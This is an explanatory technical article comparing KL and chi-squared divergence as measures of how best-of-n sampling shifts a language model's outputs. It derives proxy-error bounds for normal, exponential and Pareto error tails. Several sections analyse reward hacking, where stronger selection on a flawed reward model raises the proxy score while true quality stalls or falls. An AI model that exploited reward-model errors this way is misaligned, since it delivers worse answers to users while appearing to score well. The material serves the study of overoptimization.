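# Best-of-n sampling measured in chi-squared versus KL divergence

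## What is best-of-n sampling, and what do KL and chi-squared divergence measure?

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a second model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Developers also use the method to produce training material. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites Llama 2, whose developers trained it further on the highest-scoring answers.

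Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of n answers, which shifts the output away from what the model would ordinarily write. KL and chi-squared divergence are two common measures of this shift, since a divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n, KL divergence grows like log n and chi-squared divergence grows like n/2, so with 1,000 samples the first is below 10 and the second is roughly 500. Which one better predicts problems depends on how the scoring model goes wrong.

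### Drawing n answers and keeping one

The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw n answers to a prompt, independently, from the base model (many papers call it the reference policy).
2. Score each answer with a reward model, which is a model that predicts how much people would like an answer, or whether the answer is correct.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and throw away the rest.

Best-of-n sampling changes the probabilities of the answers without changing the base model's weights. In a small example from Beirami and colleagues, the base model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one of them is better. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n, or 1 in 16 at n = 4. Best-of-n therefore defines a new policy, which is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

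The reward model's score, usually called the proxy reward, stands in for the quality the developers want, called the true reward. The difference between the two is the proxy error. An answer can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain answers of both kinds. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value and so overpays.

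Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ran best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with an off-the-shelf reward model. As n grew, accuracy rose and then declined, even though the selected answers kept scoring well. This is reward hacking, in which stronger selection on the proxy reward raises the proxy while the true reward stalls or falls. Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a stricter definition, under which the optimized policy has to end up worse than the base policy. A best-of-n policy that is past its peak but still better than the base model would count as hacking only under the first definition.

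The winner's curse does not by itself make the true reward fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the case where the true reward and the proxy error are independent and normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, half of every extra point of proxy reward is real improvement, so more selection raises the true reward by less than the proxy reward but never lowers it. In their experiments the true reward did fall, so they concluded that either the errors had some other distribution or another mechanism was also involved.

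### Why researchers track distance from the base model

A reward model is trained on examples that cover only some kinds of answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fitted a reward model to human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They then optimized policies against an early version of that model, some lightly and some hard. Human judges preferred the lightly optimized summaries to those from the starting model. Under harder optimization their approval dropped, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. In their main training runs, the team penalized KL divergence from the starting model, partly to keep the summaries close to the kind the reward model had been trained on.

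The same reasoning applies to best-of-n. Developers fit and test a reward model on typical answers, so they know its accuracy only on those answers. Huang and colleagues make this explicit by measuring the reward model's quality as its mean squared error over answers drawn from the base model.

Such an average can be small even when the reward model is badly wrong about a rare answer. Suppose the base model writes a certain strange answer once in 1,000 tries, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points. The answer adds only 0.001 × 10² = 0.1 to the mean squared error, and a test set of a few hundred answers may well not include it. If a new policy gives that answer 5% of the time, the answer's contribution rises to 0.05 × 10² = 5. The reward model hasn't changed, but the error counts 50 times as much because the answer is 50 times as likely.

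Beirami and colleagues give a second reason for staying close to the base model, which is that a policy with a small KL divergence from it largely keeps its abilities. This reason doesn't depend on reward models.

### The two divergences, worked by hand

The factor of 50 is a density ratio, the probability of an answer under the new policy divided by its probability under the base model. Write p for the base probability, q for the new one, and w = q/p for the ratio. Both divergences summarize w over all possible answers:

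- KL divergence is the average of ln w under the new policy: the sum of q × ln w. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.
- Chi-squared divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under the base model: the sum of p × (w − 1)².

Both divergences are zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Here are their values for a prompt with three possible answers, the rarest of which is the strange answer from above.

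| Answer | Base p | New q | Ratio w | KL term, q ln w | Chi-squared term, p(w − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.799 | 0.350 | 0.438 | −0.289 | 0.252 |
| Good | 0.200 | 0.600 | 3 | 0.659 | 0.800 |
| Strange | 0.001 | 0.050 | 50 | 0.196 | 2.401 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.566 | 3.453 |

The good answer contributes most to the KL divergence. The strange answer contributes 70% of the chi-squared divergence, although even the new policy gives it only one time in twenty.

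A little algebra explains the difference. Expanding the square turns chi-squared into the base-model average of w², minus twice the base-model average of w, plus 1. The average of w under the base model is always 1, because p × w = q and the q's sum to 1. And the average of w² under the base model equals the average of w under the new policy. Hence

1 + chi-squared = the average of w under the new policy.

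This average ratio is the coverage coefficient. In the table it is 0.35 × 0.438 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.05 × 50 = 4.453. Chi-squared divergence is this average minus 1, while KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, which greatly shrinks large ratios.

If the strange answer were ten times rarer under the base model, at 0.0001, with the freed probability going to the ordinary answer and the new policy unchanged, the ratio for the strange answer would rise from 50 to 500. KL would rise from 0.57 to 0.68, and chi-squared from 3.45 to 25.95. In general, if the new policy gives an answer a fixed probability q while its base-model probability p shrinks, the answer's KL term grows with the logarithm of 1/p, and its chi-squared term grows roughly in proportion to 1/p.

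*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that KL divergence never exceeds ln(1 + chi-squared), which never exceeds chi-squared. For the table, these three values are 0.57, 1.49 and 3.45. A small chi-squared divergence therefore guarantees a small KL divergence, but the reverse isn't true, because a policy can make a sufficiently rare answer more likely with only a small increase in KL and a huge increase in chi-squared. Some papers instead use the middle quantity, ln(1 + chi-squared), which is the Rényi divergence of order 2.

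Chi-squared figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two because the papers define the divergence differently. Huang and colleagues' best-of-n paper and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) both put 1/2 in front of the formula, so in those papers the coverage coefficient is 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. Van Erven and Harremoës omit the 1/2. The table's total would be 1.73 with the 1/2 included.

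KL became the usual measure early on. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to raise the reward. They found that at equal average reward, the reinforcement-learning policy had moved farther from its starting point. Gao and colleagues then plotted both methods against KL, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, but warned that the two methods consume KL so differently that it should not be used to compare them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still expresses the amount of optimization, including by best-of-n, as a KL budget.

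### Light and heavy tails

The harm a ratio of 50 or 500 can do depends on how large the proxy error gets on rare answers. The tail of the error's distribution describes this through how fast the chance of an error above x shrinks as x grows.

The normal distribution has a light tail. A standard normal variable exceeds 5 about three times in ten million draws and exceeds 10 essentially never. The Pareto distribution has a heavier tail, with a chance of exceeding x equal to x^(−a) for x of at least 1. With a = 3, it exceeds 5 once in 125 draws and 10 once in 1,000, and doubling the threshold always divides the chance by 8. The parameter a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail.

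*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, under which a distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, e^(tx) times the probability of exceeding x goes to infinity as x grows. This means the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The average of e^(tX), called an exponential moment, is therefore infinite for every positive t. This is true of a Pareto variable with any index, but not of a standard normal variable, for which the average is e^(t²/2), which is finite for every t.

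Ordinary moments are finite under weaker conditions. The moment of order k is the average of X^k, which for the Pareto distribution is a/(a − k) when k is below a, and infinite otherwise. With a = 3, the average is 1.5 and the average square is 3, but the average cube is infinite. With a = 1.5, the average is 3, but the average square is infinite.

The distinction matters because arguments based on the two divergences require different moments to be finite. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, note that the standard KL arguments require finite exponential moments, which heavy-tailed distributions lack. The corresponding chi-squared argument requires only a finite mean square, which a Pareto error with an index above 2 has.

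A language model with a limited answer length can write only finitely many answers, so the error has a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues accept this and treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers. That definition seems sensible, but it doesn't settle whether real reward models have such errors.

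The phrase "heavy-tailed" also shifts meaning from paper to paper:

- Zhang and colleagues study tails that fall at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to scale, and call them heavy when θ is below 1. Such a tail can lack every exponential moment, but all its ordinary moments are finite. Pareto tails are heavier than anything in this family, so results for it do not carry over to them.
- Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, scale the proxy reward to lie between 0 and 1, and a heavy tail in their sense means that many answers score close to the maximum. In one of their heavy cases 63% of answers would fall within 0.01 of the top score. Nothing in that setting is unbounded.
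- Huang and colleagues, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the word to a policy that spreads its probability widely over answers, which they regard as a virtue.
- *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) concerns the tail of the reward itself. Best-of-n can go on improving under a heavy-tailed reward if correct answers dominate the extreme scores, so a heavy-tailed reward need not mean a harmful heavy-tailed error.

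## How far does best-of-n move from the base model under each measure?

Both divergences are averages of functions of the density ratio between best-of-n and the base model. That ratio depends only on the number of draws and on where an answer ranks among the answers the base model would write.

### The density ratio

An answer's quantile u is the probability that a fresh draw from the base model gets a proxy reward no higher than that answer's. An answer at u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of what the base model writes. We assume for now that no two answers tie and that no single answer has a noticeable probability. The quantile of a base-model draw is then uniform between 0 and 1, so a tenth of the draws have u above 0.9.

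Best-of-n returns the draw with the largest quantile. That quantile is below u only if all n draws are below u, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the returned answer's quantile, n × u^(n−1). The base model's density is 1 everywhere, so the density ratio is

w(u) = n × u^(n−1).

At n = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile is about 37 times as likely as under the base model. An answer at the 95th percentile is only 0.62 times as likely, and a median answer is almost never selected. The ratio of the two probabilities is largest at u = 1, where it equals n.

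This formula doesn't include the size of the rewards. If a developer multiplied the top scores by a million without changing their order, best-of-n would return the same answers and neither divergence would change. So neither divergence shows how large the proxy errors are.

The ratio w(u) can be written as n × e^((n−1) ln u), so best-of-n reweights the base model by the exponential of a score, which is (n−1) times the log of the quantile u. Policies of this form give the highest average reward for their KL divergence, which helps explain why KL has been a natural measure for best-of-n. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that best-of-n is exactly the KL-optimal policy when the reward is a rising linear function of ln u, and (given no ties) only then.

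### The two integrals

KL divergence is the average of ln w under the new policy. Since ln w = ln n + (n−1) ln u, all that's needed is the average of ln u when u has density n × u^(n−1). Integration by parts gives −1/n. Hence

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

Chi-squared divergence is the base-model average of w² minus 1. The square of the ratio is n² × u^(2n−2), which integrates to n²/(2n−1). Hence

chi-squared = n²/(2n−1) − 1 = (n−1)²/(2n−1).

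The second formula comes from Theorem 5 of Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), which covers every f-divergence. An f-divergence is the average of f(w) under the base model, for some convex function f that is zero at w = 1. Taking f(w) = w ln w gives KL, and f(w) = (w−1)² gives chi-squared. The theorem bounds each f-divergence of best-of-n by the integral of f(n × u^(n−1)) over u from 0 to 1, and the bound is exact under the no-ties assumption made above.

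| n | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | ln(1 + chi-squared) | ln n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 | 2.11 | 2.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 49.25 | 3.92 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499.25 | 6.22 | 6.91 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 4,999.25 | 8.52 | 9.21 |

For all but the smallest n, chi-squared is within 0.01 of n/2 − 3/4. Calling it "about n" correctly implies linear growth but overstates the value by a factor of about two. In papers that put 1/2 in front of the definition, the value is about n/4. Doubling n roughly doubles chi-squared and adds about 0.69 nats to KL.

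Mroueh's theorem also covers some less common measures, including total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of answers. It can't exceed 1, and for best-of-100 it is 0.945. Only the top 4.5% of the base model's answers become more likely, and best-of-100 returns one of those 99% of the time. By this measure, best-of-100 has moved nearly as far from the base model as a policy can, so increasing n further barely changes the distance.

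The other is KL divergence with the two policies swapped, so that the average runs over the base model's answers. It equals n − 1 − ln n, or 94.4 nats at n = 100, and grows in proportion to n because best-of-n makes poor answers so unlikely. The slow logarithmic growth therefore holds only for KL taken in the usual direction, and the swapped KL grows even faster than chi-squared.

### The same figures on one scale

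For best-of-n, the gap between a KL divergence of 3.62 and a chi-squared divergence of 49.25 comes mostly from the measures' different scales, not from a change in the policy that KL misses. The fair comparison is between KL and ln(1 + chi-squared), which never differ by more than 0.31 nats in the table. The exact difference is 1 − 1/n − ln(2 − 1/n), which rises towards 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307, as n grows.

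The Rényi divergence of order α makes this more precise. It is 1/(α−1) times the logarithm of the base-model average of w^α. Van Erven and Harremoës show that order 1 (defined as a limit) is KL divergence, order 2 is ln(1 + chi-squared), and order infinity is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. The divergence never decreases as the order increases, because higher orders give more weight to large ratios.

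For best-of-n without ties, Mroueh derives the whole family at once:

order-α divergence = 1/(α−1) × ln( n^α / (α(n−1) + 1) ).

When n is large, the Rényi divergence of order α is close to ln n minus the constant (ln α)/(α−1). This constant is 1.39 at order 1/2, 1 at order 1 and 0.69 at order 2, and it shrinks to zero as the order goes to infinity. The divergence therefore grows like ln n at every order above zero, and the choice of order changes only the constant.

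Under best-of-n, the two divergences come mostly from the same answers, whereas in the earlier three-answer example they came mostly from different ones. At n = 100, the top 1% of the base model's answers make up 63% of what the user receives, and they contribute 73% of the KL and 86% of the chi-squared. As expected, chi-squared is more concentrated in the highest-ranked answers.

Each divergence is also a function of n alone, as long as there are no ties, and each rises with n. A limit on one is therefore a limit on the other. Capping KL at 5 nats allows n up to 402, as does capping chi-squared at 200.5. A plot of true reward against chi-squared has the same peak, at the same n, as a plot against KL, but with the horizontal axis stretched. A developer who knows n learns nothing more about this particular policy from either divergence. The choice of divergence matters when one wants a guarantee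 about the proxy error or compares best-of-n with a policy of some other shape.

### Ties and repeated answers

The no-ties assumption fails in practice because language models write the same short answer many times and some reward models give only a few distinct scores. Beirami and colleagues showed that ln n − (n−1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and others had for years quoted it as the exact value.

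The derivation starts from the exact probability of each answer when there are finitely many. Let F be the probability that a base-model draw scores no higher than the answer, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns the answer with probability F^n − (F⁻)^n. In terms of quantiles, an answer with probability F − F⁻ occupies the interval from F⁻ to F, and its density ratio is the average of n × u^(n−1) over that interval. Averaging flattens the peak of this curve, which cannot raise the average of a convex function, so KL, chi-squared and every other f-divergence are at or below their no-ties values. Tied answers share an interval in the same way if the procedure breaks ties at random.

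The shortfall can be large. In the model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other, sampling at n = 4 gives the better answer a density ratio of 1.875 and the worse one 0.125. The KL is then 0.46 against the formula's 0.64, and the chi-squared is 0.77 against 1.29. More draws change very little, because the better answer's probability can only rise from 1/2 to 1. KL therefore never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, and chi-squared never exceeds 1, whereas at n = 100 the formulas would give 3.62 for KL and 49.25 for chi-squared.

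A reward that only marks answers right or wrong produces the same effect with many distinct answers. If the base model is right with probability s, the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is

((1−s)/s) × (1 − (1−s)^(n−1))²,

a formula from *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) (stated there for n+1 draws). It levels off at (1−s)/s. On a problem that the base model solves once in 100 tries, chi-squared is 39.3 at n = 100, not far below the no-ties 49.25. At n = 1,000 it is 99.0, against 499.25. Once at least one right answer is almost certain to be among the draws, further draws have nothing left to select for.

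The accuracy of the KL formula depends on how n compares with the probability of individual answers. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates KL by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With n = 100 and no answer more likely than one in a million, the error is below 0.02 nats. Answers several paragraphs long should meet that condition easily. But if the highest-scoring answer has base probability ε and n is much larger than 1/ε, the error grows like ln(nε) without limit.

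They also computed the gap for real prompts, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with the answer's log-likelihood as the reward. For prompts whose answers vary little, such as a question about the capital of France, the formula was already substantially wrong at n of about 20.

KL can level off more than once. In one constructed case, the model has five possible answers, and the best has probability 1 in 10,000. KL flattens early, once best-of-n has settled on the best of the four common answers. It climbs again when n approaches 10,000 and the rare answer starts to turn up, a rise that can't be predicted from the curve at n = 100.

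Beirami and colleagues propose estimating the true KL from the base model's probability for the answer that best-of-n returned. An answer with base probability ε appears among n draws with probability 1 − (1−ε)^n, so its density ratio is at most [1 − (1−ε)^n]/ε. Averaging the logarithm of this limit over returned answers gives their simplest estimator, a proven upper bound on the KL. They conjecture that a second, tighter estimator is also an upper bound on average, and this held in tens of thousands of random trials.

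The correction implies that published reward-KL curves based on the formula overstated best-of-n's KL, so they understated how much reward it gets for a given KL. When answers repeat, KL and chi-squared also carry information that n doesn't. For example, best-of-1,000 barely moves from the base model on a question with one obvious answer, which a measured KL or chi-squared would show but n would not.

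### Every rule that returns one of n draws

Best-of-n is one way to choose among n draws, and there are many others. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, define a selection rule as any procedure, random or not, that looks at n independent draws and returns one of them. A human judge reading all n answers would count, and so would a reward model with its scores scrambled. A two-line argument limits all of them:

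1. The rule can return an answer from a set A only if at least one of the n draws lands in A, and the probability of that is at most n times the base probability of A. So the density ratio is at most n.
2. The coverage coefficient, 1 + chi-squared, is the average density ratio under the new policy, so it is at most n as well. Hence chi-squared is at most n − 1.

The same limit on the ratio gives KL of at most ln n. No assumption about the reward model enters, and none about ties.

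We can improve on this by using the exact probability that at least one of n draws lands in a set of base probability p, which is 1 − (1−p)^n. Best-of-n without ties gives this probability to the top-scoring share p of answers, for every p, and no rule that returns one of the n draws can give more to any set of the same base probability. By the majorization inequality, a standard result on convex functions, best-of-n without ties therefore has the largest possible value of every f-divergence among these rules. Its KL divergence, ln n − (n−1)/n, and its chi-squared divergence, (n−1)²/(2n−1), are upper bounds for all such rules, including best-of-n with ties.

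Soft best-of-n, for example, is designed to stay below the ceiling. It picks one of the n draws with probability proportional to e^(β × reward), so a higher β favors high rewards more strongly. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) quotes a bound on its KL divergence of ln( n / (1 + (n−1)e^(−βR)) ), where R is the maximum reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 2, the bound is 1.94 nats at n = 100 and stays below 2 nats for any n.

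The argument depends on the number of draws being fixed. Suppose a developer instead keeps drawing until an answer lands in the top 1% of scores, a procedure that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. This takes 100 draws on average. Its density ratio is 100 across that top 1% and zero elsewhere, so its KL is ln 100, or 4.61, and its chi-squared is 99. That is about twice the chi-squared of best-of-100, for the same average number of draws.

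### Why KL is always the smaller, and how much smaller it can get

KL never exceeds ln(1 + chi-squared), whatever the two policies. Under the new policy, KL is the average of ln w, and 1 + chi-squared is the average of w. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of ln w is at most the logarithm of the average of w (Jensen's inequality). Nishiyama and Sason (2020), in *On Relations Between the Relative Entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications*, derive the same inequality from the fact that the Rényi divergence of order 1, which is KL, cannot exceed that of order 2, which is ln(1 + chi-squared).

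KL gives no general upper bound on chi-squared, because the gap between them can grow without limit as an answer becomes rarer under the base model. The choice of divergence matters for a policy that makes a very rare answer much more likely. If the policy raises one answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, KL is about 0.02 nats and chi-squared is about a million.

No selection rule with a moderate n can produce it, because the density ratio in that example is a billion. Nishiyama and Sason note that once the density ratio has an upper limit, there are tight bounds on KL divided by chi-squared in both directions. For a ratio of at most n, the reverse bound works out as

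chi-squared ≤ KL × (n−1)² / (n ln n − n + 1).

At n = 100 the multiplier is 27.1, so a rule that returns one of 100 draws and has a KL of 0.1 nats has a chi-squared of at most 2.7. The multiplier grows roughly as n/(ln n − 1), so the bound loosens as n rises, but at any fixed n a small KL still guarantees a small chi-squared.

The same asymmetry appears in the number of draws needed to imitate a given target policy. Block and Polyanskiy find that roughly chi-squared/ε draws, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to get within a total variation distance ε of the target. If one knows only the target's KL, the number is roughly e^(KL/ε), and for the worst targets no selection rule can do much better. Best-of-100, which uses 100 draws, has a KL of 3.62 and a chi-squared of 49.25. For a target with these divergences and ε = 0.1, the chi-squared estimate is on the order of 500 draws, before the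 logarithmic factors, while the KL estimate is more than 10^15.

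## How much proxy error can best-of-n exploit when the error is heavy-tailed?

Best-of-n can't return an answer whose proxy error exceeds the largest among its n draws, so the expected size of that largest error limits how much error the method can exploit on average. This limit depends heavily on the tail. With normal errors, going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises it from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. With Pareto errors of tail index 3, it rises from 5.5 to 32 standard deviations.

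A developer rarely knows the whole distribution of the errors. A change-of-measure bound needs less information, because it bounds the average error under the new policy using a divergence and some moments of the error under the base model. KL and chi-squared divergence give different bounds, and the KL bound fails first as the tail gets heavier.

### Three bounds on the average error

Let X be an answer's proxy error, with mean μ and standard deviation σ under the base model, and let w be the density ratio. The new policy's average error is the base-model average of wX. Because w averages 1, the shift in average error can be written as

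shift = the base-model average of (w − 1)(X − μ).

Each bound splits this product into a part that depends only on the policy and a part that depends only on the error.

For KL, the tool is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Pick any t above 0 and reweight the base model by e^(t(X−μ)), dividing by the average of that factor, M(t), so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The new policy's KL divergence from this reweighted policy works out as KL − t × shift + ln M(t), where KL is its divergence from the base model. No KL divergence is negative, so

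shift ≤ (KL + ln M(t)) / t, for every t above 0.

For a normal error, ln M(t) is t²σ²/2. The best choice of t is then √(2 × KL)/σ, so the shift is at most σ × √(2 × KL). Mroueh proves this for every sub-Gaussian reward, meaning one whose exponential moments are no larger than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ, and the same proof works for a sub-Gaussian error. The argument needs M(t) to be finite for some positive t, but a heavy-tailed error has no such t, so the bound is infinite.

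For chi-squared, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is enough. The average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The root mean square of w − 1 under the base model is the square root of chi-squared, and that of X − μ is σ. Hence

shift ≤ σ × √chi-squared.

This bound needs only a finite variance.

Hölder's inequality extends the idea to other moments. Choose an order k above 1 and let α = k/(k − 1). Then

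average of w|X| ≤ (average of w^α)^(1/α) × (average of |X|^k)^(1/k).

The proof uses the inequality ab ≤ a^α/α + b^k/k, which holds for any non-negative a and b because 1/α + 1/k = 1. We first scale w and |X| so that E[w^α] and E[|X|^k] both equal 1. Substituting the scaled w and |X| for a and b and averaging then gives E[w|X|] ≤ 1/α + 1/k = 1.

For best-of-n without ties, the average of w^α is n^α/(α(n−1)+1), the quantity inside the Rényi formula. Since α(n−1)+1 is at least n, the first factor is at most n^(1/k), and

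average error under best-of-n ≤ n^(1/k) × (average of |X|^k)^(1/k).

If the error has k finite moments, best-of-n can raise the average error no faster than n^(1/k). This follows from the fact that the largest of n error magnitudes, raised to the power k, is at most the sum of all n magnitudes, each raised to the power k.

### Selecting on the error alone

The worst case is a prompt on which all answers are equally good. The proxy then ranks answers only by their error, and best-of-n picks the answer with the largest of n errors. For a Pareto error with tail index a and scale 1, the error at quantile u is (1−u)^(−1/a). Integrating this against n × u^(n−1) gives an expected maximum close to Γ(1 − 1/a) × n^(1/a), where Γ is the gamma function. For a = 3, the constant Γ(1 − 1/a) is 1.354.

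The table compares the rise in average error above the base-model mean with the three bounds. The normal and exponential errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the Pareto errors have a scale of 1. The Hölder column uses whichever order gives the lowest bound. For the exponential and Pareto errors, which are never negative, this column shows the Hölder limit on the average error after subtracting the base-model mean.

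| Error | n | Actual rise | KL bound | Chi-squared bound | Hölder bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 7.02 | 2.83 |
| Normal | 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 70.7 | 4.14 |
| Exponential | 100 | 4.19 | 5.48 | 7.02 | 4.48 |
| Exponential | 10,000 | 8.79 | 10.7 | 70.7 | 9.35 |
| Pareto, index 3 | 100 | 4.79 | none | 6.08 | 7.99 |
| Pareto, index 3 | 10,000 | 27.7 | none | 61.2 | 51.2 |
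| Pareto, index 1.5 | 100 | 54.8 | none | none | 113 |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 10,000 | 1,240 | none | none | 3,460 |

For normal errors, the KL bound is within 8% of the true value. The chi-squared bound is nearly three times the true value at n = 100 and 18 times the true value at n = 10,000.

The chi-squared bound uses only the variance, and an error can rise much more under best-of-n than a normally distributed error with the same variance. Suppose the error at quantile u is a constant plus a multiple of u^99. Then X − μ is proportional to w − 1 for best-of-100, so Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality and the mean error rises by the full 7.02 standard deviations. Most answers have an error slightly below the mean, but at the 99th percentile the error is 5.1 standard deviations above it. This error isn't even heavy-tailed, since it never exceeds 14.1 standard deviations. Any bound that uses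 only the variance must cover this case, so none can improve on the chi-squared bound for best-of-n.

The KL bound uses M(t), which depends on every moment of the error, so it is much tighter than the chi-squared bound when the high moments are small. The gain comes from using more information about the tail, which is possible without KL. In the Hölder column, the eighth moment alone lowers the bound for normal errors at n = 100 to 2.83, and for exponential errors the Hölder bound is tighter than the KL bound.

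With a Pareto index of 3, the KL bound is useless because it depends on every moment. The variance is finite, at 0.75, so the chi-squared bound still holds, and at n = 100 it is only 27% above the actual rise. The bound loosens as n increases further, because it grows like the square root of n while the actual rise grows like the cube root.

Real errors have a maximum, which makes the KL bound finite but still loose. If the Pareto distribution with index 3 stops at 1,000, the best choice of t is about 0.02, and the KL bound at n = 100 is about 180. The actual rise is still about 4.8, and the chi-squared bound is still about 6.1.

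Best-of-n has finite average error whenever the base model does, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely. The KL bound is still vacuous because it has to hold for every policy with the same KL divergence, and some of those policies exploit a heavy tail far more than best-of-n does.

### Tail index 2 and below

When the tail index is 2 or less, the error has infinite variance, so the chi-squared bound also becomes vacuous. Best-of-n's density ratio is unchanged and its chi-squared divergence is still about n/2, but the bound scales with σ, which is now infinite.

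Hölder's inequality still gives a bound for any order k between 1 and the tail index. For an index of 1.5, order 1.4 gives a bound that grows as n^0.71, while the true rate is n^0.67. Orders closer to 1.5 bring the exponents closer together, but the moment of order k is 1.5/(1.5 − k), which grows without limit as k approaches 1.5. The bounds in the table are two to three times the actual rise, which is loose but more informative than no bound. If the index is 1 or less, the average error is infinite even before selection, so no finite bound exists.

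Some heavy tails are much lighter than any Pareto tail. A log-normal error (one whose logarithm is normal) has no finite exponential moment, so the KL bound places no limit on the average error. But all its ordinary moments are finite, so Hölder's inequality can be applied at every order, which shows that the average error under best-of-n grows more slowly than any positive power of n. The lack of a finite KL bound is therefore only weak evidence that best-of-n will exploit the error heavily.

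The chi-squared bound also depends on σ, which in practice must be estimated from a sample. For a Pareto error with index 3, the fourth moment is infinite, so a few extreme answers dominate the estimate. A sample without any of them would make the estimates of σ and the bound too small.

### Selecting on true reward plus error

In practice, answers differ in quality, and the proxy reward is the true reward V plus the error X. The bounds and the ceiling still apply because they hold whatever the selection is based on. They don't show how much true reward the user gains, which depends on how much of the top scores comes from V and how much from X.

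Kwa and colleagues study this with a simpler kind of selection: draw an answer at random from those whose proxy reward is at least some threshold c. Their Theorem 5 has four assumptions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. It means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as a single error does.
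- The tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a factor of c. Precisely, c^p × P(V > c)/P(X > c) goes to zero for some p above 1.

Under these conditions, the average true reward of the answers above the threshold returns to the base-model average as c goes to infinity, even though the proxy reward rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. The last condition is fairly demanding. For example, if the error has a Pareto tail with index 3, a true reward with a Pareto tail needs an index above 4.

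The gain vanishes because, when the error is heavy-tailed, a better answer's quality barely helps it pass a high threshold. An answer with true reward v passes a threshold c if its error is at least c − v. With a Pareto error of index 3 and a threshold of 100, an answer with true reward 1 passes (100/99)³ times as often as one with true reward 0, or about 3% more often. With a standard normal error and a threshold of only 10, it passes about 15,000 times as often.

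The proof splits the possible values of v into four ranges:

1. For ordinary values of v, the chance of a large enough error is almost the same for all of them, so the threshold hardly changes their relative frequencies.
2. Very low values are rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error.
3. If v is well above average but still well short of c, the error has to be large as well. For a subexponential error, two large contributions are much less likely than a single enormous one.
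4. Values of v near c or above could pass on quality alone, but the assumption about the tails makes them much rarer than errors of that size.

Only the first range matters in the limit, and there the average of V is close to its base-model value.

Their Theorem 6 covers very light tails. It assumes that the true reward V and the error X are independent, that V has a finite mean but no upper limit, and that P(X > c + 1)/P(X > c) goes to zero as c rises, as it does for a normal error. Then the average true reward of answers above the threshold c goes to infinity. The proof compares answers whose true reward is below any chosen level b with those above b + 1. The better answers need at least one unit less error to pass, so as c rises they become overwhelmingly more common among the answers that pass. The average therefore eventually exceeds any b.

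### From a threshold to best-of-n

Best-of-n amounts to threshold selection with a random threshold, the second-best proxy reward among the n draws. If that reward is c, the selected answer is distributed exactly like a base-model answer that scores above c. On average, a fraction 2/(n+1) of the base model's answers score above this threshold, or about 2% for best-of-100.

As n grows, the second-best score rises past any fixed level, so Theorems 5 and 6 both carry over to best-of-n. The true reward returns to the base average with independent errors of the kind in Theorem 5, and grows without limit with errors of the kind in Theorem 6.

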